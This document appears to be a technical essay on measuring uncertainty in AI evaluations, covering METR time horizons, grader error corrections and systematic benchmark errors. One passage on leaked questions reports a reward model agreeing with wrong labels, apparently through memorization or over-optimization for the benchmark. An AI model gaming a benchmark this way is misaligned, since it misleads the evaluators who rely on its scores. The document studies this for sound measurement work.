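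### From loss to benchmark score

Predicting a benchmark score requires a second curve, which converts loss L to accuracy s. Suppose this curve is logistic, with s = 1/(1 + exp(10(L − 2))). A predicted loss of 2.00 ± 0.03 then gives a score of 50 ± 7 percent. Near 90 percent, where the curve is flatter, the same error in the loss changes the score by only about 3 points. The second curve's constants also have errors, and its shape may be wrong.

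Downstream scores often don't follow a simple scaling law. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data and found that scores closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), logistic curves predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.6 percentage points. A neural network that also used each model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens reduced this error to 2.0 points.

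Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from training compute, without first predicting loss. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy well. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) deals with benchmarks on which small models score zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. It gives the models hints of varying strength, measures how accuracy changes with hint strength and model scale, and uses that relationship to predict scores without hints.

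The conversion from loss to score is most reliable when the training data stay the same. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) studied a related step, from training loss to loss on other test sets, and found that changing the training data shifted the relation substantially, while the model's architecture and size had little or no effect. A laboratory that changes its data mixture for the large run therefore can't rely on a conversion curve from its small runs, even if the intervals around the curve are narrow.

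Even with the same data, models with similar losses can have different scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight random seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the initial parameter values changed. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) includes such variation in its 95% prediction intervals for leaderboard scores, nearly all of which contained the observed score. Most of the intervals' width came from scores varying around the law, and much less from errors in the estimated constants.

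## Carrying uncertainty from task times to METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses an AI model's ability as a length of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much sooner. METR also fits a trend to the horizons of successive models. Getting from timed human attempts to that trend takes several estimates, and METR's published intervals reflect only some of the errors in those estimates.

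### From human working times to a doubling time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps.

1. **Time people on each task.** METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This amounts to averaging their logarithms, so 20 and 80 minutes give 40 minutes. For 29% of the tasks METR has no valid human times and uses an expert's estimate.
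2. **Treat the time as a difficulty.** METR assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount.
3. **Fit a curve to each model.** The model attempts every task several times, usually six or eight. A program then finds the two constants h and β for which the formula p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))) best predicts the results. Here p is the chance of success on a task with human time t, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Tasks from large families of similar tasks get less weight.
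4. **Read off the horizon.** The chance of success is 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. Solving for p = 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).
5. **Fit a line across models.** METR plots the logarithm of h for frontier models against their release dates. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

METR's figures imply a β of about 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, so the model's 80% horizon is roughly 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon of 12 hours.

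The two horizons are not separate measurements, because they come from the same two constants. METR's Thomas Kwa pointed out in January 2026 that a model can get better at tasks it usually fails and still get a lower 80% horizon, because the new successes flatten the curve. The formula also gives a horizon even for success rates that the data can't support, such as a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds for Opus 4.6. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly graded.

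### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

METR calculates its 95% intervals with a three-level bootstrap. The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families. In each repetition, the program draws families at random with replacement, then tasks within each drawn family, then attempts within each drawn task. It recalculates the weights, refits h and β, and records h. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recorded values.

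Drawing whole families accounts for similarity among tasks in a family, as Qiu's bootstrap over templates did. Drawing tasks as well as attempts matters because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked this for 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result. If attempts were independent and succeeded at the rates the curve predicts, this would happen about 60% of the time.

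Every repetition uses the same human times and the same formula for the curve. The interval therefore shows how much h might change with other tasks of the same kind, if METR knew exactly how long each task takes people and success followed a logistic curve.

### Why ± fails for a time horizon

For Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Half the width of that interval is 9 hours 18 minutes, but writing the result as 4 h 49 min ± 9 h 18 min would include negative horizons and exclude everything above 14 hours 7 minutes. Centering the ± on the interval's midpoint would give the correct endpoints, but the central value would then be 11 hours 7 minutes, more than twice the estimate.

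The error is better expressed as a factor than as a number of hours. The lower end of the interval is the estimate divided by 2.7, and the upper end is the estimate multiplied by 4.2. A single factor wouldn't describe both sides, because even on a logarithmic scale the interval is uneven, extending 1.4 doublings below the estimate and 2.1 above. It is best to publish both ends and to take their logarithms before any further calculation.

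On METR's current task suite, Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon is 320 minutes (170 to 729) and GPT-5's is 214 minutes (117 to 480), a ratio of 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives a range for the ratio of about 0.35 to 6.2. Combining the logarithmic errors by the root-sum-of-squares rule gives roughly 0.54 to 4.2. The right interval is probably narrower still, because both models attempted the same tasks. But METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so the published intervals don't show how far the errors move together. Refitting both models to the same resampled tasks in each repetition would measure this.

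The long upper side comes from uncertainty in the slope, β. Suppose a model's success rate on 15-minute tasks is known exactly, but β could be 25% higher or lower than its estimate. If the model's estimated horizon is one hour, h could lie between about 45 and 95 minutes; if it is 12 hours, h could lie between about 5.5 and 44 hours. As with a scaling law, an error in the slope matters more the further the curve extends from the data that fix its height. Lowering β by 25% also moves the horizon more than raising it by 25%, because ln h depends on 1/β.

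Long tasks help estimate the slope for strong models. METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released in early 2026, increased the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, and the interval became 40% narrower on a logarithmic scale. If its width depended only on the total number of tasks, it would have narrowed by about 14%, and if it depended only on the number of long tasks, by about 33%. The new long tasks therefore probably account for most of the narrowing.

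This table gives some of METR's estimates on the 228 tasks. The last two columns show the estimate divided by the lower bound and the upper bound divided by the estimate.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Factor below | Factor above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | 1.6 | 1.7 |
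| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the intervals "blow up" because the models have nearly exhausted the benchmark. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper part of the interval depends entirely on the assumed curve. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

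All the rows except the last predate a correction made on 3 March 2026. METR's program included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The bootstrap could not have revealed the mistake, because the program applied the same penalty in every repetition.

### What the interval leaves out

After the correction, METR's Alexander Barry tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Opus 4.6's result changed the most, because its horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

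| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Same slope β for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjustment for noise in task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise adjustment | 5 h 20 min |
| The same, with a curve that allows rare failures on easy tasks | 5 h 9 min |

Barry concludes that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside the published interval. Each change by itself does, but the last combination puts the estimate slightly below the lower bound of 5.3 hours. Barry still considers task selection, which the interval covers, the largest source of uncertainty.

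A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Fitting penalizes confident wrong predictions heavily, so a few such failures flatten the whole curve. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Because better results can lower the 50% horizon, an evaluator can't find its range just by refitting the curve to the lowest and highest possible scores.

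Barry also tried 11 other ways of estimating the curve. For Opus 4.6, estimates from the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted its results from the other families. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which suggests that the data are too sparse to estimate a separate slope for each.

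About 15% of the tasks are public, so models might have seen them in training. Excluding them changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Nearly all of that drop came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. On one of them, Opus 4.5 never succeeded and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign of memorization in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks elsewhere, so Barry attributes the drop to the effect that a few tasks can have on one model's horizon.

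**Noise in task times.** Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of about 4. Averaging four successful attempts shrinks the factor of 3 to about 1.7. But METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the times are least certain for the long tasks, which matter most for the strongest models.

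This noise widens the interval and also pushes up the 50% horizons of the strongest models, because the longest times in a noisy list are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. To estimate the bias, Barry used SIMEX, which adds extra noise to the task times, measures how the horizon changes as the noise increases, and extrapolates back to zero noise. The result for Opus 4.6 was 36% below the original estimate. It is very uncertain, because doubling the variance of the noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. A simpler check, capping every task time at eight hours, lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%.

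The reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and their trend, which made the horizons' intervals 14% wider. If the new error is independent of the old one, it must be about 55% as large, since √(1 + 0.55²) ≈ 1.14. Interval arithmetic would have added the new error in full and widened the intervals by 55%.

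An error shared by all the human times has a much larger effect. METR's testers might be faster or slower as a group than the professionals a reader has in mind. ErnestScribbler calculated that a shared error as large as the spread in speed between individuals would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about as large as METR's published error for most models.

METR also ignores failed human attempts. If someone gives up after five hours, the task probably takes more than five hours, at least for people like them. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Kwa defends leaving them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, but agrees that including them would lengthen the measured times. Barry's adjustment for noise lowers the horizon, while ErnestScribbler's adjustment for failed attempts raises it,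 so correcting only one of the two biases could move an estimate further from the truth.

**Time as a measure of difficulty.** Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task equally harder for AI. They replaced the straight line implied by this assumption with a flexible curve that can only rise, and estimated each task's difficulty from the results of all 26 models. The curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore needs to improve much less to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

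The study's method predicted results on held-out families better than the baseline on all 12 measures. The estimates changed most for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates lie outside METR's 95% intervals. The two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. The study also gives each model an ability score that does not refer to human time. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the study's own horizons do. METR's horizons may therefore be a good guide to overall ability on the suite even where the number of minutes is wrong.

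METR's intervals apply to self-contained tasks that a program can grade, mostly in software. According to Kwa, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter, a difference far larger than any of the errors above.

### Why a shared error largely cancels in the trend

ErnestScribbler's doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, even though the horizons moved by much more. This is because the success curve depends on human time only through the ratio h/t. If METR's testers were slow and every task time is 2.3 times too long, every fitted h is also 2.3 times too long, and β stays the same. On a logarithmic scale, this moves all the models up by the same distance, so the line through them keeps its slope and the doubling time doesn't change.

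Interval arithmetic would not account for error that the horizons share if it treated each horizon's error separately. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes and Opus 4.5 has one of 320 minutes, a 5.3-fold increase. If each horizon could independently be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the increase could be anywhere from 1.0-fold, or almost no progress, to 28-fold. If both are wrong by the same factor in the same direction, the increase is still 5.3-fold. Dividing two horizons means subtracting their logarithms, so the shared error cancels just as a common grader's error cancels in the difference between two scores.

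An error that grows with task length doesn't cancel. Kwa argues that even this would matter little over the long run, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. An error that makes the longest tasks look twice as long as they are, relative to the shortest, adds one doubling and changes the doubling time by about 8%. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 there were only 2.4 doublings. If the longer tasks were half as long as METR estimates, there were only 1.4, and the true doubling time over that period was about 70% longer than the estimate. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with the warning that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

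ErnestScribbler describes a possible bias of this kind that can't be tested with the public data. METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. The times for hard tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy tasks, the horizons of recent models would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

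A change of tasks can also tilt the trend. When METR introduced the larger suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These are the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR gives them:

| Models included | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 197 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
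| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The 197-day figure uses the old estimates for pre-2023 models, which METR did not retest. For models since 2023, the new doubling time is inside the old interval. This is less reassuring than it seems, as METR notes, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks were already in the old suite. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

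Extrapolation magnifies small errors in a doubling time. A doubling time of 131 days means that horizons grow about 7-fold in a year. The ends of its interval, 107 and 161 days, give 10.6-fold and 4.8-fold growth. Over two years, the range is 23-fold to 113-fold, even if the trend continues unchanged.

When METR changed its task suite, it also changed the software that runs the agents. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both programs. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes with the old program to 78 with the new one, well within o3's interval of 49 to 171 minutes. But in a paired test, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old program. The published intervals were far too wide to reveal this difference because they include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, and both runs used the same tasks.

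### The November 2026 update

METR released a new version of its time-horizon plot on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite.

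*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026, The Information) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days). A 40-hour horizon would have exceeded the longest task in the old suite. The new doubling time is near the fast end of the interval METR had published for models since 2023.

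Longer tasks can show where the strongest models start to fail, which should lower the upper bounds. But four human attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work, so a suite with many such tasks has to rely more on estimated lengths. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty may also stop rising steadily with human time beyond the range tested so far. If it flattened again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, a small improvement in a model could lengthen its horizon many times over.

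## Adding errors that repeated measurement does not reveal

In the 1930s Albert Michelson and colleagues measured the speed of light more than a thousand times over two years. Their average was 299,774 km/s, and the accepted value today is 299,792 km/s. The spread of the measurements implied a random error of less than 1 km/s in the average, but the average was off by 18 km/s. *Experimental Uncertainty Estimation and Statistics for Data Having Interval Uncertainty* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2007) uses this case to show that repetition does not reveal an error that shifts every measurement the same way.

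Benchmarks have such systematic errors too. A score is the true value plus a systematic error b and a sampling error. Adding questions shrinks the sampling error but leaves b unchanged. If b is 3 points and the 95% half-width is also 3 points, the interval contains the true value only 50% of the time. With four times as many questions, the half-width falls to 1.5 points and the interval contains the true value only 2.5% of the time. Carrying the half-width correctly through an average or a fitted curve doesn't help, because the half-width doesn't include b.

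### How large the hidden errors are

**Wrong answer keys.** CMT-Benchmark has 50 problems in condensed matter theory. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists checked every problem and reference answer, repaired 29 problems and removed one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 61.0% over four attempts at each original problem and 87.2% on the corrected set, with the same grader. This shift of 26.2 points is about twice the sampling error on 50 questions, which is at most about ±13.5 points. Some repairs added a missing assumption to the question, so not all of the gain comes from wrong keys.

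**Biased graders.** PHYBench, another physics benchmark, grades answers with a program that compares formulas. The physicists checked 56 questions on which the program had rejected all of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. On 40, the model was right and the program had failed to recognize an equivalent formula. The question or answer key was at fault on 13, and the model was wrong on only three. The physicists checked only rejected answers here, so they measured how often the grader fails right answers but not how often it passes wrong ones.

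**Leaked questions.** A model that has seen a benchmark's answers in training may reproduce even the wrong ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a statistical model of item difficulty to find mislabeled items in tests of reward models, which score other models' answers. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land calls this consistent with leaked data or with over-optimization for the benchmark. The effect on the total score depends on which explanation is right. If the model had memorized a random share of the labels and otherwise behaved like its peers, that share would be (0.78 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or 65%. Memorization would then raise a true score of 80% to 93%.

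**Prompts and test software.** Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, sent 401 questions from two safety benchmarks to GPT-5.3 Instant, three times each, through both OpenAI's programming interface and the ChatGPT website. Without web search, the website scored lower by 2.8 points on one benchmark (79.1% against 81.9%) and 2.6 on the other (85.9% against 88.5%). Only the second gap was statistically significant. With search, the website scored 3.8 points higher on the second benchmark. The website adds its own hidden instructions to each question, so these gaps combine the effects of prompt wording and software. An evaluator can measure the effect of wording separately by running the test with many different prompts, as in the MMLU results that Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed. The variation between wordings then becomes part of the sampling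 error.

Correcting a score for each defect in turn may not work. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a benchmark for sorting scanned documents, in which about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. Correcting the labels raises measured accuracy, removing duplicates lowers it, and changing the program that reads text from the scans can raise or lower it by 4.1 to 8.3 points. The combined effect is not the sum of these separate effects, so the paper measures accuracy again after fixing all the defects together.

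### Combining a bound with a sampling error

When fixing everything is impossible, an evaluator can still allow for the errors:

1. Bound each systematic error by an interval.
2. Describe the sampling error by a probability distribution, as in the earlier sections.
3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for every combination of systematic errors within the bounds, and take the lowest and highest ends.
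4. Report the systematic range and the sampling error separately, as well as the combined range.

For a systematic error between −B and B and a sampling half-width h, the combined half-width is B + h. Averaging scores reduces the sampling error but not the systematic bound. If nine scores each have a systematic bound of ±2 and an independent sampling error of ±3, their average has a systematic bound of ±2 and a sampling error of ±1, for a total of ±3. Adding more such benchmarks would bring the total closer to ±2 but never below it.

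If a share w of the answer keys is wrong, the score and the true accuracy can differ only on those questions, so the systematic error is at most w. The bound is tighter for scores near 100%. A model that scores 98.8% on RVL-CDIP disagrees with the labels on 1.2% of documents. If 10.5% of the test labels are wrong, its true accuracy is between 88.3% and 90.7%, depending on whether those disagreements fall on correct or wrong labels.

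### Correcting a pass rate for grading errors

Suppose a grader accepts a share r of the right answers and rejects a share s of the wrong ones. If the true pass rate is θ, the observed pass rate is

q = rθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ).

The second term is the wrong answers that slip through. Solving for θ gives

θ = (q + s − 1)/(r + s − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models that grade answers.

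Take q = 0.70, r between 0.90 and 0.96, and s between 0.85 and 0.95. The result decreases with r and, because r is greater than q, increases with s. Its lowest value is therefore 0.55/0.81 = 0.679, at r = 0.96 and s = 0.85, and its highest is 0.65/0.85 = 0.765, at r = 0.90 and s = 0.95. The true pass rate is between about 0.68 and 0.76. Direct interval arithmetic would give a wider range, 0.60 to 0.87, because s appears twice in the formula.

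Now suppose q has a 95% interval of 0.70 ± 0.03, as it would with about 900 questions. Using 0.67 for the low end and 0.73 for the high end gives 0.64 to 0.80. If the bounds on r and s hold, this range contains the true pass rate at least 95% of the time, because it includes the corrected 95% interval for the grader's actual r and s. The range is slightly wider than necessary. When r and s are at one extreme, sampling error can realistically make the range miss on only one side, so 1.645 standard errors are enough, rather than 1.96, which gives about 0.65 to 0.79.

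An evaluator could report this as "0.72, with 0.68 to 0.76 for grading error and ±0.04 for sampling". A reader can then see that more questions would reduce only the sampling error.

When one grader scores two models, the uncertainty in the difference between them depends heavily on whether r and s are the same for both. Suppose the grader passes 72% of model A's answers and 68% of model B's. If r and s are the same for both models, A's true lead is 4 points divided by r + s − 1, which is between 4.4 and 5.3 points. If each model can have its own r and s within the bounds, the difference can be anywhere from −3.7 to 13.4 points.

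### Published corrections for language models as judges

The ranges for r and s could come from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also graded. About 280 right answers and 140 wrong ones would give 95% half-widths of 0.03 for r and 0.05 for s. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the three independent sampling errors with the formula

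Var(θ) = [SE_q² + θ²SE_r² + (1 − θ)²SE_s²]/(r + s − 1)².

Without their small-sample adjustments, this gives 0.723 ± 0.048, or about 0.675 to 0.771. The interval is much narrower than 0.64 to 0.80 because independent errors partly cancel. This calculation is better if people have measured r and s on the same kind of answers.

Lee and colleagues tested their method in simulations with r = 0.9, s = 0.7, 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. Their intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every value they tried, while intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it at most of those values. On votes from Chatbot Arena, coverage was 95% to 99%, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. For every judge they tried there, using the human labels to grade the models directly would have given a more precise estimate.

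Treating r and s as exact would hide much of this uncertainty. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit. They use a few human labels to estimate the judge's error rates and many judge labels to estimate the failure rate. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, every practical method they compared was less likely to certify a safe model than a test given the judge's exact error rates.

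*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of comments from different reviewers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known answers, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The Wilson intervals for these rates are 77% to 93% and 91% to 99%. The study carried this uncertainty into its results with a bootstrap that resampled whole papers and both error rates. The method still assumes, as the paper states, that both rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs.

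That assumption can fail badly when evaluators reuse one calibration for several models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was truly ahead by 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as judge, the results were:

| Method | Estimate of Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
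|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Same correction, calibrated for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, calibrated for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction increased the error. The judge was far worse at grading Gemma, with an r + s − 1 of 0.09, than Qwen, with 0.38. The correction divides by r + s − 1, so a small value magnifies any mismatch. PPI++, which adjusts the average of the human labels by a multiple of the difference in judge scores between the test and calibration sets, identified the right leader but overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends publishing r, s and r + s − 1 for each model, with intervals, before anyone relies on a shared calibration. A small difference between models doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the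 difference in r + s − 1 included zero, but the shared correction still turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a clear deficit of 8.9.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error. If calibration gives r₀ and s₀ but the true rates for an agent are r and s, the corrected pass rate is off by

[θ(r − r₀) + (1 − θ)(s₀ − s)]/(r₀ + s₀ − 1),

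however many answers the judge grades. With r₀ = 0.93, s₀ = 0.90 and a true pass rate of 0.72, an agent whose right answers the judge accepts only 80% of the time would score 11 points too low. A drop of this size is plausible. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of three judges of web agents, in which r fell from between 84% and 88% on the shortest third of task records to between 18% and 48% on the longest.

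In their simulated benchmark of four agents, a shared correction had an error of up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four correctly in 250 trials. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 1.6% of the time. They instead have people regrade a random sample of each agent's answers. A statistical model first predicts whether each answer is right, using the judge's verdict and features of the task. The evaluator then takes the average difference between the human grades and the predictions in the sample, giving more weight to answers that were less likely to be chosen, and adds it to the average prediction. The result is unbiased even if the model predicts poorly. With this regrading, the largest error fell below 0.3 points, and the intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time.

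In the worked example, a simple version uses the grader's own verdicts as predictions. Regrading a random 300 of the 900 answers would give a 95% half-width of about 3.9 points. This turns the grading error into a sampling error, so the evaluator no longer needs bounds on r and s.

### Probability bounds analysis

Probability bounds analysis generalizes the four-step procedure. It describes an uncertain quantity with a probability box, or p-box, which is a pair of curves that bound the probability that the quantity is at most x, for every x. The true cumulative distribution curve can lie anywhere between them. The method gives the same answers as interval arithmetic when an evaluator knows only a range, and it agrees with ordinary simulation when the evaluator knows the full distribution, since the two curves then coincide.

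In the grading example, each pair of values for r and s gives its own curve for the true pass rate. The leftmost curve is centered at 0.679 and has its 2.5th percentile at 0.64. The rightmost is centered at 0.765 and has its 97.5th percentile at 0.80. These two percentiles give the same range as before. The box also bounds other quantities, such as the probability that the true pass rate exceeds 0.70, which is 13% on the leftmost curve and over 99.9% on the rightmost. Better measurements of the grader are therefore needed to tell whether the true pass rate exceeds 0.70.

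The method can also drop the assumption that errors are independent, by using the Fréchet bounds. Ferson and colleagues add two quantities, one with six measurements and one with nine, where each measurement is itself a range:

| Method | 95% range for the sum |
|---|---|
| Standard method, using the midpoints | 8.5 to 14.6 |
| Probability bounds, independent errors | 6.5 to 16.6 |
| Probability bounds, any dependence | 4.9 to 18.1 |

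The range is about two-thirds wider than the standard one if we allow for the width of the measurements, and a little more than twice as wide if we also allow for any dependence.

### The objection from metrology

Many metrologists would treat the two kinds of error alike. The international guide to measurement uncertainty, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), treats probability as a degree of belief. The guide argues that anyone who knows enough to suspect a systematic error also knows enough to give it a distribution, "however simply constructed". A range with no preferred values becomes a uniform distribution, whose standard deviation is the half-width divided by √3. This standard deviation then enters the root-sum-of-squares rule like any other.

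This is reasonable because an evaluator rarely believes that every bias is at its worst simultaneously, and someone who has to weigh costs and benefits needs probabilities. JCGM also points out that statistical estimates are not automatically more reliable than judgment. With ten observations, for example, the estimated standard error is uncertain by about 24%.

Ferson and colleagues reply that not knowing a fixed value is different from variation between measurements. A uniform distribution assigns a 50% chance to the value being in the middle half of the range, which knowing only the range does not justify. Averaging makes the problem worse. When they replaced the ranges in their second data set with uniform distributions, the standard error rose only from 0.68 to 0.71, so the result barely reflected the imprecision of the measurements. Similarly, if nine scores had independent biases distributed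 uniformly within ±3 points, their average bias would have a 95% probability of being within about ±1.1 points. But if all nine share a grader, the average can be off by the full 3 points. JCGM's rules handle a known common cause correctly, but they also allow analysts to treat a correlation as zero when there is too little information to estimate it.

For the grading example, the methods compare as follows:

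| Treatment of r and s | Range for the true pass rate |
|---|---|
| Ignore grading errors | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Sampling errors from calibration (Lee and colleagues) | 0.675 to 0.771 |
| Uniform distributions (JCGM) | 0.672 to 0.774 |
| Bounds | 0.641 to 0.800 |

The JCGM interval contains the true pass rate 95% of the time on average over many graders whose r and s are spread evenly over the ranges. But most evaluations use one grader. If its rates are r = 0.96 and s = 0.85, the interval contains the true pass rate only about 64% of the time, and using the same grader for the next test repeats the error. Assuming a distribution for r and s is justified if the evaluator has audited many similar graders and knows how their error rates vary. Without that evidence, the bounds are safer. Publishing the two parts separately lets readers who prefer a distribution apply their own.

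### When a bound is a measurement

A systematic bound that comes from checking a random sample of the cases it applies to has a sampling error too. If experts check 100 random questions and find five wrong keys, the Wilson interval for the share of wrong keys runs up to 11.2%, so the bound on the score's error should be ±11.2 points instead of ±5. If r, s and q all have 95% intervals, the Bonferroni inequality guarantees only 85% coverage for the combined range.

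A bound on an average must allow any possible score for the cases that nobody checked. Ansari and colleagues had enough experts to review only 56 of the 70 problems in the physics benchmark CritPt. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82.6% on those 56 before any repairs to the questions. Under the same procedure, its average on all 70 would be between 66.1%, if it scored zero on the other 14, and 86.1%, if it got them all right. Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% for the same model on all 70. The two evaluations used different reference answers and graders and may have allowed different tools, but their results differ by at least 33 points. On a benchmark with a weight of 10%, an error that large would move the Intelligence Index by about 3.4 points, as much as the 95% half-width from the choice of questions.

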